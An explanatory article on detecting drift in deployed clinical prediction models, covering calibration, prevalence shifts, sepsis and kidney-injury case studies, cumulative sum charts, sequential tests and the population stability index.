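# Drift alerts and uncertainty displays for clinical AI models in use

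## What drift means for a clinical model

A clinical prediction model takes information that a hospital already holds about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or will develop it later. This information may be a few measurements, such as age and the level of a protein in the blood, or a whole image, such as a mammogram. Developers build some of these models with ordinary regression and others with deep neural networks. Researchers test the model on patients whose outcomes they know, and hospitals may then use it for years. During that time, the patients change, hospitals replace scanners and laboratory tests, doctors adopt new treatments, and sometimes somebody changes the model itself. Drift is any such change, after the model goes into use, that may make it perform differently than it did in testing.

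### What the model outputs, and what testing establishes

ADNEX is a useful example because its test data are public. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. To act on that probability, a surgeon needs a decision threshold, the risk above which the woman gets advanced rather than conservative surgery. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should come from weighing the harms of the two possible mistakes. The usual threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, so the choice is partly a judgement about harm.

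Most imaging models also score each scan and compare the score with a cut-off, though the radiologist may see only a mark on the image or a recommendation to recall the patient.

To validate a model, researchers compare its probabilities with labels, which are the confirmed outcomes or diagnoses. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the development data. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting, which is closer to what happens when a hospital buys the model. Performance often differs greatly between the two. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a systematic review in which 81% of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology performed worse on external data.

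The data used to develop ADNEX came from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The external test included 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer. Its sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) was therefore 95%, its specificity (the share of benign tumours left unflagged) was 64%, and its positive predictive value (the share of flags that were right) was 72%.

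Those figures are part of the model's validated behaviour, meaning the performance it showed in testing for a stated population, purpose and decision threshold. In this test, 72% of flags were right, but nearly half the women had cancer. That percentage is likely to be lower in a clinic where one tumour in twenty is malignant, and a later calculation shows how far it can fall.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

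Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, although every woman's predicted risk would then be far below the 10% threshold.

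Calibration is agreement between stated and observed risk. Of patients given a 30% risk, about 30% should have the outcome. The crudest check, calibration in the large, divides the number of patients who had the outcome by the sum of the predicted probabilities, and the result should be 1. For ADNEX it was 1.23, so the women in the test had 23% more cancers than the model predicted, even though most people would call its AUROC very good.

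A finer check fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own predictions, both on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (predicted log-odds)

The calibration intercept is the fitted a when b is held at 1. It is another measure of calibration in the large, with a target of 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average. The calibration slope is the fitted b when b is left free, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme: too high for the patients at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to the target. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report a worse slope of 0.63 for a coronary artery disease model that was developed at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

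Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error instead. To calculate it, analysts group patients by predicted risk and take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the share of patients who had the outcome in each group. They then average these differences, weighted by group size. The result depends on how they draw the groups, and because it ignores the direction of each difference, a hospital cannot use it to determine whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

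The Brier score measures discrimination and calibration together. It is the average of (p − y)² over all patients, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not, so lower is better. A useless model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the condition, 0.09 when 10% do and 0.0475 when 5% do. The score therefore improves if a disease becomes rarer over time, even when the model is no better. A scaled version divides the model's score by the useless model's score and subtracts the result from 1, so 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

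Even when a model ranks patients well, its calibration matters quite a lot if doctors treat everyone above a fixed risk. An external validation on 2 million British patients compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

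### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model keeps the same parameters after release until someone approves a new version. Its validated behaviour is easy to state because the model in use is the one researchers tested, but its performance can still change after release. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021), a plan for updating a heart-attack algorithm called T-MACS, attributes part of the expected decline to the algorithm being static and derived from one sample over one period.

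An adaptive model's parameters change after release, through retraining on new patients or tuning to one patient. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes such a system for hospital patients with COVID-19 in New York. Its software checked calibration on a sliding window of 2,000 patients, moved the window 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever miscalibration passed a limit. The updated models stayed calibrated through the waves of the pandemic and outperformed their original versions. Updates can also cause drift, for instance by making a model less accurate on a rare disease that recent patients did not have.

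Hospitals don't always know which kind they have. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an early test of GPT-4, a language model that its vendor hosts and can change, on a radiology training examination. When researchers repeated the questions several months later, GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the ordinary randomness of language models rather than a change of version, but users can't easily separate the two.

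### Three things that can change around a model

Researchers classify drift by which of three quantities has changed. With X as the inputs and Y as the outcome, these are P(X), the distribution of inputs among the patients the model is used on; P(Y), the prevalence of the outcome; and P(Y|X), the risk of the outcome for a patient with given inputs.

A change in P(X) is data shift, whether or not the model becomes less accurate. In the simplest case, P(Y|X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients that a hospital then uses on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. If the model estimated risk correctly for every kind of patient before the shift, it still does. But the number of patients who cross the threshold changes, and that alone can alter a ward's workload or the number of people who receive treatment.

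Drift caused by new equipment is harder to classify. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the view of an expert group at the British medicines regulator, the MHRA. One of their examples is a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a subtle software update to the mammography machine, although the AI model itself had not changed. They classify this as data shift because the distribution of pixel values changed. Strictly, P(Y|X) must also have changed, because the same pixel values now came from different breasts. Blood tests have the same problem when a laboratory changes its assay. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) cites nine real-world examples in which a change in how an input was measured worsened calibration.

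P(Y), the share of patients who have the disease, changes in an epidemic. In the textbook version of this shift, P(X|Y) stays constant, meaning that patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that underestimates risk when it is used at a hospital where 20% do. P(Y) can also change because hospitals define sepsis differently, and a hospital that adopts a new definition immediately changes its sepsis rate even though its patients are the same.

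Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same inputs carry a different risk. New treatments are the obvious cause. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death soon after heart surgery, quickly became outdated because surgical results were improving so fast. A patient of the same age with the same heart function had a better chance of survival than the model predicted. New diagnostic criteria have a similar effect, since the same patient is given a different label.

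These categories overlap. By Bayes' theorem, if P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, P(Y|X) must change too, so a pure change in prevalence is also concept drift under the definition just given. But prevalence can rise without concept drift if a hospital admits more high-risk patients whom the model already scores correctly. COVID-19 vaccination made the disease both rarer and less deadly for those who caught it. A model can also cause drift when doctors act on its warnings. If they act on a sepsis warning and the patient recovers, the patient's vital signs, the tests doctors order and the link between inputs and outcome all change at once. Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine how much each such cause contributes to a loss of performance.

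Drift happens at different speeds. An ageing population alters a model's inputs over perhaps five to ten years, while a new device or guideline can alter them within days or weeks.

### A fall in prevalence, worked through

Suppose a hypothetical model that warns of a complication has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and is run on 1,000 patients. The complication then becomes half as common, while everything else stays the same.

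| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 950 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 |
| All alerts | 170 | 135 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 30% |

Before the change, nearly half of the alerts pointed to a real case. Afterwards, fewer than a third did. The AUROC stayed the same because it compares patients who have the condition with patients who don't, and patients within each group look the same as before. A hospital would therefore not detect the change by tracking the AUROC. Counting alerts would show a drop from 170 to 135, which the hospital might mistake for an improvement.

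Calibration does suffer. With P(X|Y) fixed, the fall in prevalence from 10% to 5% multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or about 0.47, so the ranking of patients doesn't change. But a patient to whom the model still gives 30% now has a true risk of about 17%. If the hospital had set its alert threshold at 20%, it would now be alerting on patients whose true risk is as low as about 11%, though no one decided to lower the threshold.

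The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, though real epidemics and treatments can change both. Its arithmetic is still realistic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospitalisations, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.86, and had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. But only 14.5% of its alerts were correct, which is about six false alerts for every true one.

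### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

COVID-19 caused extremely abrupt drift when it reached American hospitals. Many of these hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary early-warning score. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' complaint against alert data in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They took scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, aligned them by the date of the first COVID-19 case, and counted patients who reached a score of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of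 6,634 (21%) did. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Two weeks later, the daily count had reached 1,504.

Part of the percentage rose because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the healthier patients were gone. But losing patients who never set off an alert raises the percentage without adding any alerts. The same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give 14%, and the observed figure was 21%. The remaining patients must have been scoring higher, as one would expect from wards full of people with a severe infection.

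Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. The extra alerts may well have correctly identified very ill patients, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. The case is good evidence of data shift and of a heavier burden on nurses, but it does not show whether the model had lost any discrimination or calibration. Michigan had to decide about the pause without knowing this.

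### Kidney injury over nine years

In the second case the drift was slow, and this time researchers had the outcomes. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) describes seven models that predicted hospital-acquired acute kidney injury. The researchers built them from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, using both regression and machine learning methods, including a random forest and a neural network. They then tested the unchanged models on each of the next nine years.

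All seven models continued to rank patients as well as before, but their calibration declined and they all overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew with time in the regression models, while it stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. This growth closely tracked changes in the rate of kidney injury. Changes in the association between predictors and outcome coincided with growing differences between the types of model. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospital system, also reports steady discrimination and worsening calibration in models of death within 30 days of admission, and links the overprediction to declining event rates.

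This is the same pattern as in the invented example, but over most of a decade. As the outcome became rarer, the stated risks became too high, and the AUROC did not show this error.

More recently, *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed deployed systems and also found that calibration degraded earlier and further than discrimination, while the AUROC remained acceptable for long periods. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang applied a score to successive surveys and found that stable discrimination did not guarantee stable absolute risk. This seems to be the usual pattern for risk models, though not a universal one. The tripled mammography recalls show that a change in equipment can disrupt a model within one software update, and a change that affects some patients more than others can also worsen its ranking of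 patients.

A drop in calibration may also be too small to matter. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found that models for delirium and sepsis had stable AUROCs and some calibration shift, with no effect on clinical utility. Clinical utility measures whether decisions based on the model do more good than treating everyone or no one. How much miscalibration a hospital can tolerate depends on the decision threshold and how many patients have predicted risks close to it.

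### Five approaches and what divides them

There are five main approaches to keeping a deployed model trustworthy. The most direct is to judge the model by patient outcomes. Because outcomes can take months to arrive, a second approach monitors the model's inputs and outputs and sends a drift alert to the people responsible for the model when a monitored quantity crosses a preset limit. A third gives the clinician an uncertainty display, which shows how reliable a particular output is, for example by using conformal prediction to return a set of possible answers instead of one. A fourth would show the clinician the output's provenance, meaning the model version, training population and patient data used to produce it. The fifth is based on the expectation that the model itself will have to change. It uses a predetermined change control plan, in which the regulator approves in advance the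 changes that the manufacturer may make without a new submission.

A hospital could adopt all five, but their supporters disagree about where the effort should go. They dispute whether a drift alert means patients are being harmed, whether a model's stated uncertainty stays accurate after the patient population changes, whether seeing that uncertainty improves clinicians' decisions, and who has to act when drift occurs.

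## The case for judging the model by what happens to patients

Wong and colleagues could not say whether the sepsis model had become less accurate, because they had not compared its alerts with outcomes. The Veterans Affairs researchers had outcomes, so they could measure how much worse the kidney-injury models' predictions had become. These cases illustrate the main argument for monitoring a model against labels. A hospital wants to know whether the predictions are still right, and comparing them with patients' outcomes is the direct way to find out.

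A change in the patients can raise a model's error rate, lower it, or barely affect it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a classifier that sorts cases into two classes, then changed how common each class was. When the classes looked very different from each other, the classifier stayed accurate even after one class fell from 70% of cases to 30%. When the classes overlapped, such a change could raise or lower the error rate, depending on the mix the classifier was built for. They call a shift benign if it adds less to the model's error than a tolerance chosen in advance. They argue that benign shifts should not trigger an alarm, because someone then has to investigate or retrain the model needlessly.

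With labels, the hospital also doesn't have to guess in advance what will go wrong. Errors caused by a scanner update, a new treatment or an unannounced change by the vendor all appear in the same count, which the hospital can make without access to the model's internals. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies advise hospitals to include continuing oversight of performance in their local AI governance.

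### From an outcome to an alarm

The hospital has to store every prediction and later label it with the patient's outcome. Blood tests show kidney injury within days, but other labels take longer to arrive and are less complete. A woman whose mammogram the model classifies as normal will not usually have a biopsy, so a cancer that the model missed may be found only at her next screening. The early labels therefore come mostly from flagged patients, and the hospital learns what share of flags are right long before it learns what share of cancers the model finds.

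Delay can also bias the count. If a model predicts whether patients will die within 30 days, the hospital can record a death on day 3, but it can't record a survivor until day 30. Counting each result as it arrives would therefore make the death rate look too high. The usual remedy is to wait the full 30 days for every patient, so the monitoring always runs at least a month behind.

One way to shorten the wait is to use a surrogate, an earlier outcome that stands in for the real one. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival. They accept surrogates that would be too weak to judge a drug in a trial, since a false alarm about a model does much less harm. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based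 Digital Health*, list other substitutes, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of 90. They warn that these can be noisy and can themselves degrade. For instance, if a hospital changes its coding rules, the model may appear to get worse when it hasn't. Even a correct label can mislead if an alert prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) offers a modified control chart for this problem.

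Next the hospital chooses a metric. Some metrics, such as the error rate or the Brier score, are averages over single patients, so an analyst can update them after each label. The AUROC compares patients with each other, so it needs a batch. The metric should also detect the failure that would do damage, which for many risk models is a loss of calibration. The hospital then has to decide whether to compute the metric only for all patients together or also for groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or scanner.

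Dolin and colleagues distinguish two ways to set the limit. A degradation threshold compares the model with its own past performance, so a hospital might tolerate a fall in sensitivity of up to five percentage points from the validated figure. A specification threshold is an absolute minimum, such as a sensitivity of 85%, regardless of how the model performed in testing. A very good model can decline enough to breach its degradation threshold while still performing well above the specified minimum.

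The hospital also needs a statistical test, because even a sound model makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood pressure model whose manufacturer specifies an error of at most 5 mmHg in 95% of cases. A larger error in one case out of twenty is therefore expected, and the hospital uses the test to check whether recent errors go beyond this ordinary variation.

### The cumulative sum chart

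Hospitals can borrow such a test from factories. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954, and in 2000 Steiner and colleagues adapted it to the results of surgery. The chart follows a single number, which goes up when the model is wrong and down when it is right:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

S_t is the height of the chart after patient t, starting from zero, and W_t is the weight for that patient. To find the weight, the analyst divides the probability of the observed result if the model has become worse by its probability if the model is as good as before, then takes the natural logarithm. Suppose a model was wrong for 10% of patients in testing, and the hospital wants to know quickly if that rises to 20%. An error then has a weight of ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693, which raises the chart, and a correct prediction has a weight of ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118, which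 lowers it.

If the hospital sets the limit at 3, four errors in a row bring the chart to 2.77 and a fifth sets off the alarm. One error cancels out about six correct predictions. While the error rate stays at 10%, the chart falls by an average of 0.037 per patient and mostly stays near zero. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good predictions would take the chart far below zero. If the model then started to fail, the chart would have to make up that extra distance before the alarm went off.

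At an error rate of 20%, the chart gains an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044, per patient. Dividing the limit of 3 by 0.044 gives 68, so the chart signals the rise after very roughly 70 patients. The true average is somewhat lower, because the floor stops the chart from sinking during a run with few errors. Even at the old error rate, chance takes the chart past 3 and causes a false alarm about once every 600 patients. A limit of 5 would reduce false alarms to roughly one every 5,000 patients, but the same rough calculation puts the delay at about 110 patients. Because the chart is tuned to the rise that the hospital specified, it drifts upwards only when the error rate is above about 14.5%, so it would be slow to reveal a rise from 10% to 13%.

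Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, point out that machine-learning researchers' Page-Hinkley test is mathematically equivalent to the chart quality engineers use, but that the two groups usually set the baseline differently. Quality engineers fix it from a target or an initial period, while machine-learning researchers mostly use the average of all observations so far, including the latest. A fixed baseline seems better for a clinical model, since a slow decline would pull a running average along with it.

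Steiner's version also adjusts for how ill each patient was. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) builds such a chart for a simulated hospital to detect a doubling of the odds of failure within 30 days. If the odds of death double for a patient whose risk was p, the new risk is 2p/(1 + p). A death then adds ln(2/1.05) = 0.64 to the chart if the patient's risk was 5%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. If p is the clinical model's prediction, the chart rises when the model underestimates risk.

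Feng and colleagues tested a cumulative sum chart on a simulated blood-pressure model. At the thirtieth patient they changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, and the chart crossed its limit five patients later. This case was easy because the change was fairly large and the outcome of such a forecast is known within 15 minutes.

### Why a weekly check misleads

If a hospital runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every week, a model that has not changed will still fail one test in twenty on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, and staff soon learn to ignore such alarms.

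False alarms accumulate more slowly, but don't stop, when each test uses all the data gathered so far instead of that week's patients alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of up to 1,000 observations with a known average and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about that often when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at some point quickly passed 10%.

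The textbook correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among the tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each week of one year. A monitor that runs indefinitely needs shares that keep shrinking. If each test gets half the allowance of the one before, the tenth gets about a thousandth of the total, and from then on only a very large decline in performance is likely to trigger the alarm. Shrinking the shares more slowly works better, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it still gave looser bounds than a method built for continuous checking.

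### A test that allows constant checking

That method relies on a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with 95% probability. An analyst can therefore check the results after every patient and stop once the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary 95% confidence bound holds with that probability only at one sample size, fixed in advance.

One way to construct the lower bound uses a hypothetical gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most some value. The odds are set so that his bets are fair or unfavorable to him if the claim is true. In that case, the chance that his money ever reaches 20 times his starting stake is at most 5%, however long he plays. If it does reach that level, the analyst can reject the claim, no matter how many times she has looked at the data. The lower bound is the smallest value for which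 the claim has not been rejected.

To monitor a model, Podkopaev and Ramdas first take labelled cases from before deployment and calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's original error. They then update a lower bound, L_t, on its current error after each new label or batch of labels. With ε as the tolerated increase, the alarm goes off when

L_t > U + ε

If the error has not risen by more than ε, the probability that this alarm ever goes off is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. It holds for any kind of shift, even when labels arrive late and in batches.

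A guarantee this strong needs many labels. In one simulation, 1,000 cases from before deployment gave the original error rate with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. With that margin and a tolerance of five points, the alarm for a model that was originally wrong 10% of the time would go off only when the lower bound on its current error rate passed 17.5%. If the true error rate had doubled to 20%, the hospital would probably need well over 1,000 new labels to trigger the alarm. The cumulative sum chart needed only about 70 because it treated the original 10% as exact, was set to detect one particular increase, and allowed a false alarm about every 600 patients.

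A second weakness is that the test can be slow to detect harm after a long good period. When the error rate can vary over time, the test concerns the average error since monitoring began. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for 10,000 patients and 30% of the time after that, the overall average takes another 6,000 patients to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a fresh test at every time point and raise the alarm when any of them rejects. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With each test at level δ, the guaranteed average time to a false alarm is only 1/δ observations, which is 20 at the 5% level. A hospital that wants a guaranteed average of 10,000 patients between false alarms has to run each test at 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) applies another change-detection scheme to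 the same problem and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

The experiments on real data used handwritten digits and photographs of objects, not patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean digits and then distorted the images. Only moving the digit within the frame, which looks harmless to a person, consistently set off the alarm. Drawing zigzag lines across the digit looks much worse but did not consistently set it off. This supports their claim that neither the size nor the appearance of a shift is a good guide to the damage. There is less evidence from hospitals. Feng and colleagues noted in 2022 that very few studies had evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or one private dataset.

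### Watching calibration itself

A model's error rate depends on the decision threshold and can stay level while its predicted risks become inaccurate, so for a risk model it may be better to monitor calibration directly. It is hard to choose how much recent data to use for this. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* explains that a short window reflects changes quickly but may include too few patients for a reliable estimate, while a long window is slower to reflect changes.

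*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that adjusts how many recent patients it examines based on the data. It keeps a calibration curve, which relates predicted risk to observed risk, and updates it slightly with each new outcome. It also keeps a window of recent calibration errors and compares the older errors with the newer ones. While the two are similar, the window grows and the estimate becomes more precise. When the newer errors are larger than chance would explain, the system raises an alert and offers the recent patients as data for updating the model. In simulations, those patients were mainly from after the drift began. This is more useful than an alert alone, because whoever repairs the model needs to know which patients represent the new situation.

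Franck and colleagues describe the Davis system as limited to logistic regression, while Davis and colleagues say it works with many kinds of prediction model. They may be referring to different models. The calibration curve can be a regression even when the clinical model is a neural network, because the curve uses only the predicted risks and the outcomes.

Franck and colleagues built a cumulative sum chart for the same purpose. Its weights compare two explanations of each outcome, one in which the stated probability is right and one in which it is wrong in a specified way. They express the second by shifting and stretching the prediction on the log-odds scale, much as the calibration intercept and slope do. In their example, the raw scores of an image classifier that tells vehicles from animals were so overconfident, with a fitted slope of 0.17, that a score of 99% corresponded to a true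 probability of about 66%. An analyst would have to correct scores like these before monitoring begins, or the chart would signal a fault that was there from the start. Franck and colleagues also recommend control limits that change over time, usually set by simulation, so that the risk of a false alarm stays constant when the mix of patients varies.

### Rare outcomes and small groups

Labels are scarcest where mistakes matter most. In the sepsis study described earlier, 3.3% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a single ordinary test at the 5% level, a hospital needs about 110 patients who had sepsis, which takes about 3,300 hospitalisations. To detect the same fall in a group that makes up 5% of patients, it needs about 67,000 hospitalisations in total, more than twice as many as in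 the whole study. Repeated testing raises these numbers.

Watching only overall accuracy is unsafe because it can hide a large decline in a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% in a group that makes up one patient in twenty, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. But testing twenty groups separately at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the group whose performance has fallen most, among all groups above a minimum size. They also suggest testing whether the kinds of patient the model gets right and wrong have changed, which can reveal a failure in one group even when average performance stays the same. They list reliably identifying such groups as an open problem.

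### Dolin and colleagues' case for formal tests with few labels

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in hospitals is mostly manual and sporadic, and that patients may already have come to harm by the time a clinician notices a decline. As evidence of neglect, they cite the figure that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. The review's measure is narrower than a plan for surveillance, because it counts the 62 devices (9.0%) whose summaries contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device reached the market.

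A manufacturer can have a surveillance plan without a prospective study, and the summary may omit either one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that many of these summaries lacked even the study design. The 9% is therefore good evidence that the public can learn little about surveillance. It doesn't reliably measure how much surveillance takes place, and the true share of devices with some plan could well be higher.

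Dolin and colleagues propose replacing informal checks with hypothesis tests whose error rates are known in advance. The first stage tests whether the data have changed. If they have, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. A third stage looks for the patients most affected, so that the hospital can collect labels from them and recalibrate the model. The argument is limited to predictive models and excludes language models.

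Because labels are expensive, Dolin and colleagues want to get more information from each one. In active labelling, an algorithm chooses which patients' records an expert should review, such as those on which several models disagree. An analyst can't treat the results as a random sample, because a set of hard cases would make the model look worse than it is. But Dolin and colleagues cite work on selection rules that keep a two-sample test valid and make it more powerful for the same number of labels. They also suggest training a second model to estimate the missing labels from the patient's data and the first model's prediction. This seems riskier, since the same drift could make both models less accurate.

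The paper compares its approach with three alternatives. Models that learn continuously need frequent labels and keep changing, which makes them hard to audit. Bayesian methods for finding a change point need well-calibrated prior probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. Drift detectors based on conformal prediction assume that the order of the patients carries no information, and patients from the same ward or season violate this assumption. The last objection also applies to the paper's own tests, which assume that patients within each period are independent and come from the same distribution.

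A more serious problem is that when labels are few, the absence of an alert doesn't show that the model is still good enough. Dolin and colleagues present their main performance test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but the test assumes that the model has not declined beyond the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. Suppose that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, the tolerance is five points, and the hospital has 50 new labels. The test would miss the decline more than two times in three. To demonstrate that the model is still good enough, the hospital has to start from the opposite assumption, that the model has declined too far, and collect labels until the data rule that out. With 50 labels it would usually fail to rule that out even for a model that had not changed, but it would know that it needed more labels.

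## The case for watching the data without waiting for outcomes

*One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning* acknowledges that tracking accuracy would be the ideal way to monitor a diagnostic model. But the labels arrive late or never, and collecting them might require tests that patients don't otherwise need. The hospital already has the model's inputs and output on the day of the prediction. If either starts to differ from what it was in testing, someone can investigate at once.

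*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (George, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which this worked. The team ran a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit the emergency department within 30 days. They tested it on live data at a Texas cancer hospital for 77 days without showing clinicians the results. They tracked lagging indicators, such as the AUROC, which require waiting 30 days for outcomes, and leading indicators, which are available immediately. The leading indicators were the number of predictions, the distribution of the inputs and the average predicted risk. When the connection to the health record failed, the number of predictions dropped and the measure of input drift spiked for two weeks, and the team found and fixed the fault. Monitoring outcomes would have shown nothing for a month, and would have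 left out patients for whom the model produced no prediction.

### Building a drift alert from unlabelled data

Whoever sets up such a monitor first chooses a reference window, the set of patients to compare new ones against. The validation data are the natural choice, because the model's performance on those patients is known. Comparing each month with the month before also reveals sudden changes, but it misses slow ones, because each month differs little from the last. Season also affects the comparison, so a January with many influenza cases will differ from a reference that covers a whole year, even if nothing unusual has happened.

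The next choice is the representation, which is what the software compares. It can compare each input separately, compress the patient's whole record into a few numbers, or use only the model's output. A distance then measures how far the recent patients are from the reference patients, and a threshold sets how large that distance must be to trigger the alert. If the threshold is a significance level and the test runs every week, false alarms accumulate just as they do when testing outcomes.

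### The population stability index

The simplest distance in common use comes from banks, which check with it whether today's loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit score. The analyst sorts a variable into bins and compares the share of patients in each bin:

PSI = Σ (P_j − Q_j) × ln(P_j / Q_j)

Q_j is the share of reference patients in bin j, and P_j is the share of recent patients. For example, a model's reference patients might be 50% low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, while its recent patients are 40%, 30% and 30%.

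| Bin | Reference | Recent | Difference | ln(recent ÷ reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

No bin's contribution can be negative, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. The high-risk bin contributes almost twice as much as the low-risk bin because ten points is a larger proportional change there.

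*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces the usual rule of thumb to Lewis, a writer on credit scoring. Under this rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. The example therefore counts as no substantial change, even though the high-risk group has grown by half. If the hospital alerts on everyone in that group, its nurses now get 50% more alerts.

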